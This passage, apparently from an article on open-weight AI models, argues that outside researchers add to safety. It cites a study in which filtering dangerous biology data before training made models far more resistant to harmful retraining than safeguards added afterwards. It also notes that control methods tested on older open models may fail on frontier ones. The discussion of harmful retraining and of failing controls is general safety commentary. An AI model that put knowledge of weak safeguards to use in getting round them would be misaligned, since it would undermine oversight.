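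Open-weight developers make a large contribution to safety by letting outsiders study their models. Researchers can examine a downloaded model's internals, retrain it and see what breaks, which a closed developer's ordinary interface doesn't allow. Casper says it is hard to overstate how beneficial this research is, though he works mostly on the risks. For example, in a study he worked on with EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, models trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out resisted harmful retraining about ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

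The value of that research also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If progress plateaus, outside researchers will soon have models as capable as the best closed ones, and their findings are likely to stay relevant for years. If rapid growth continues, they will always be studying models five months behind the frontier. A method that keeps those models under control might fail on models that can handle tasks 2.6 times as long, and only the closed developers could check.
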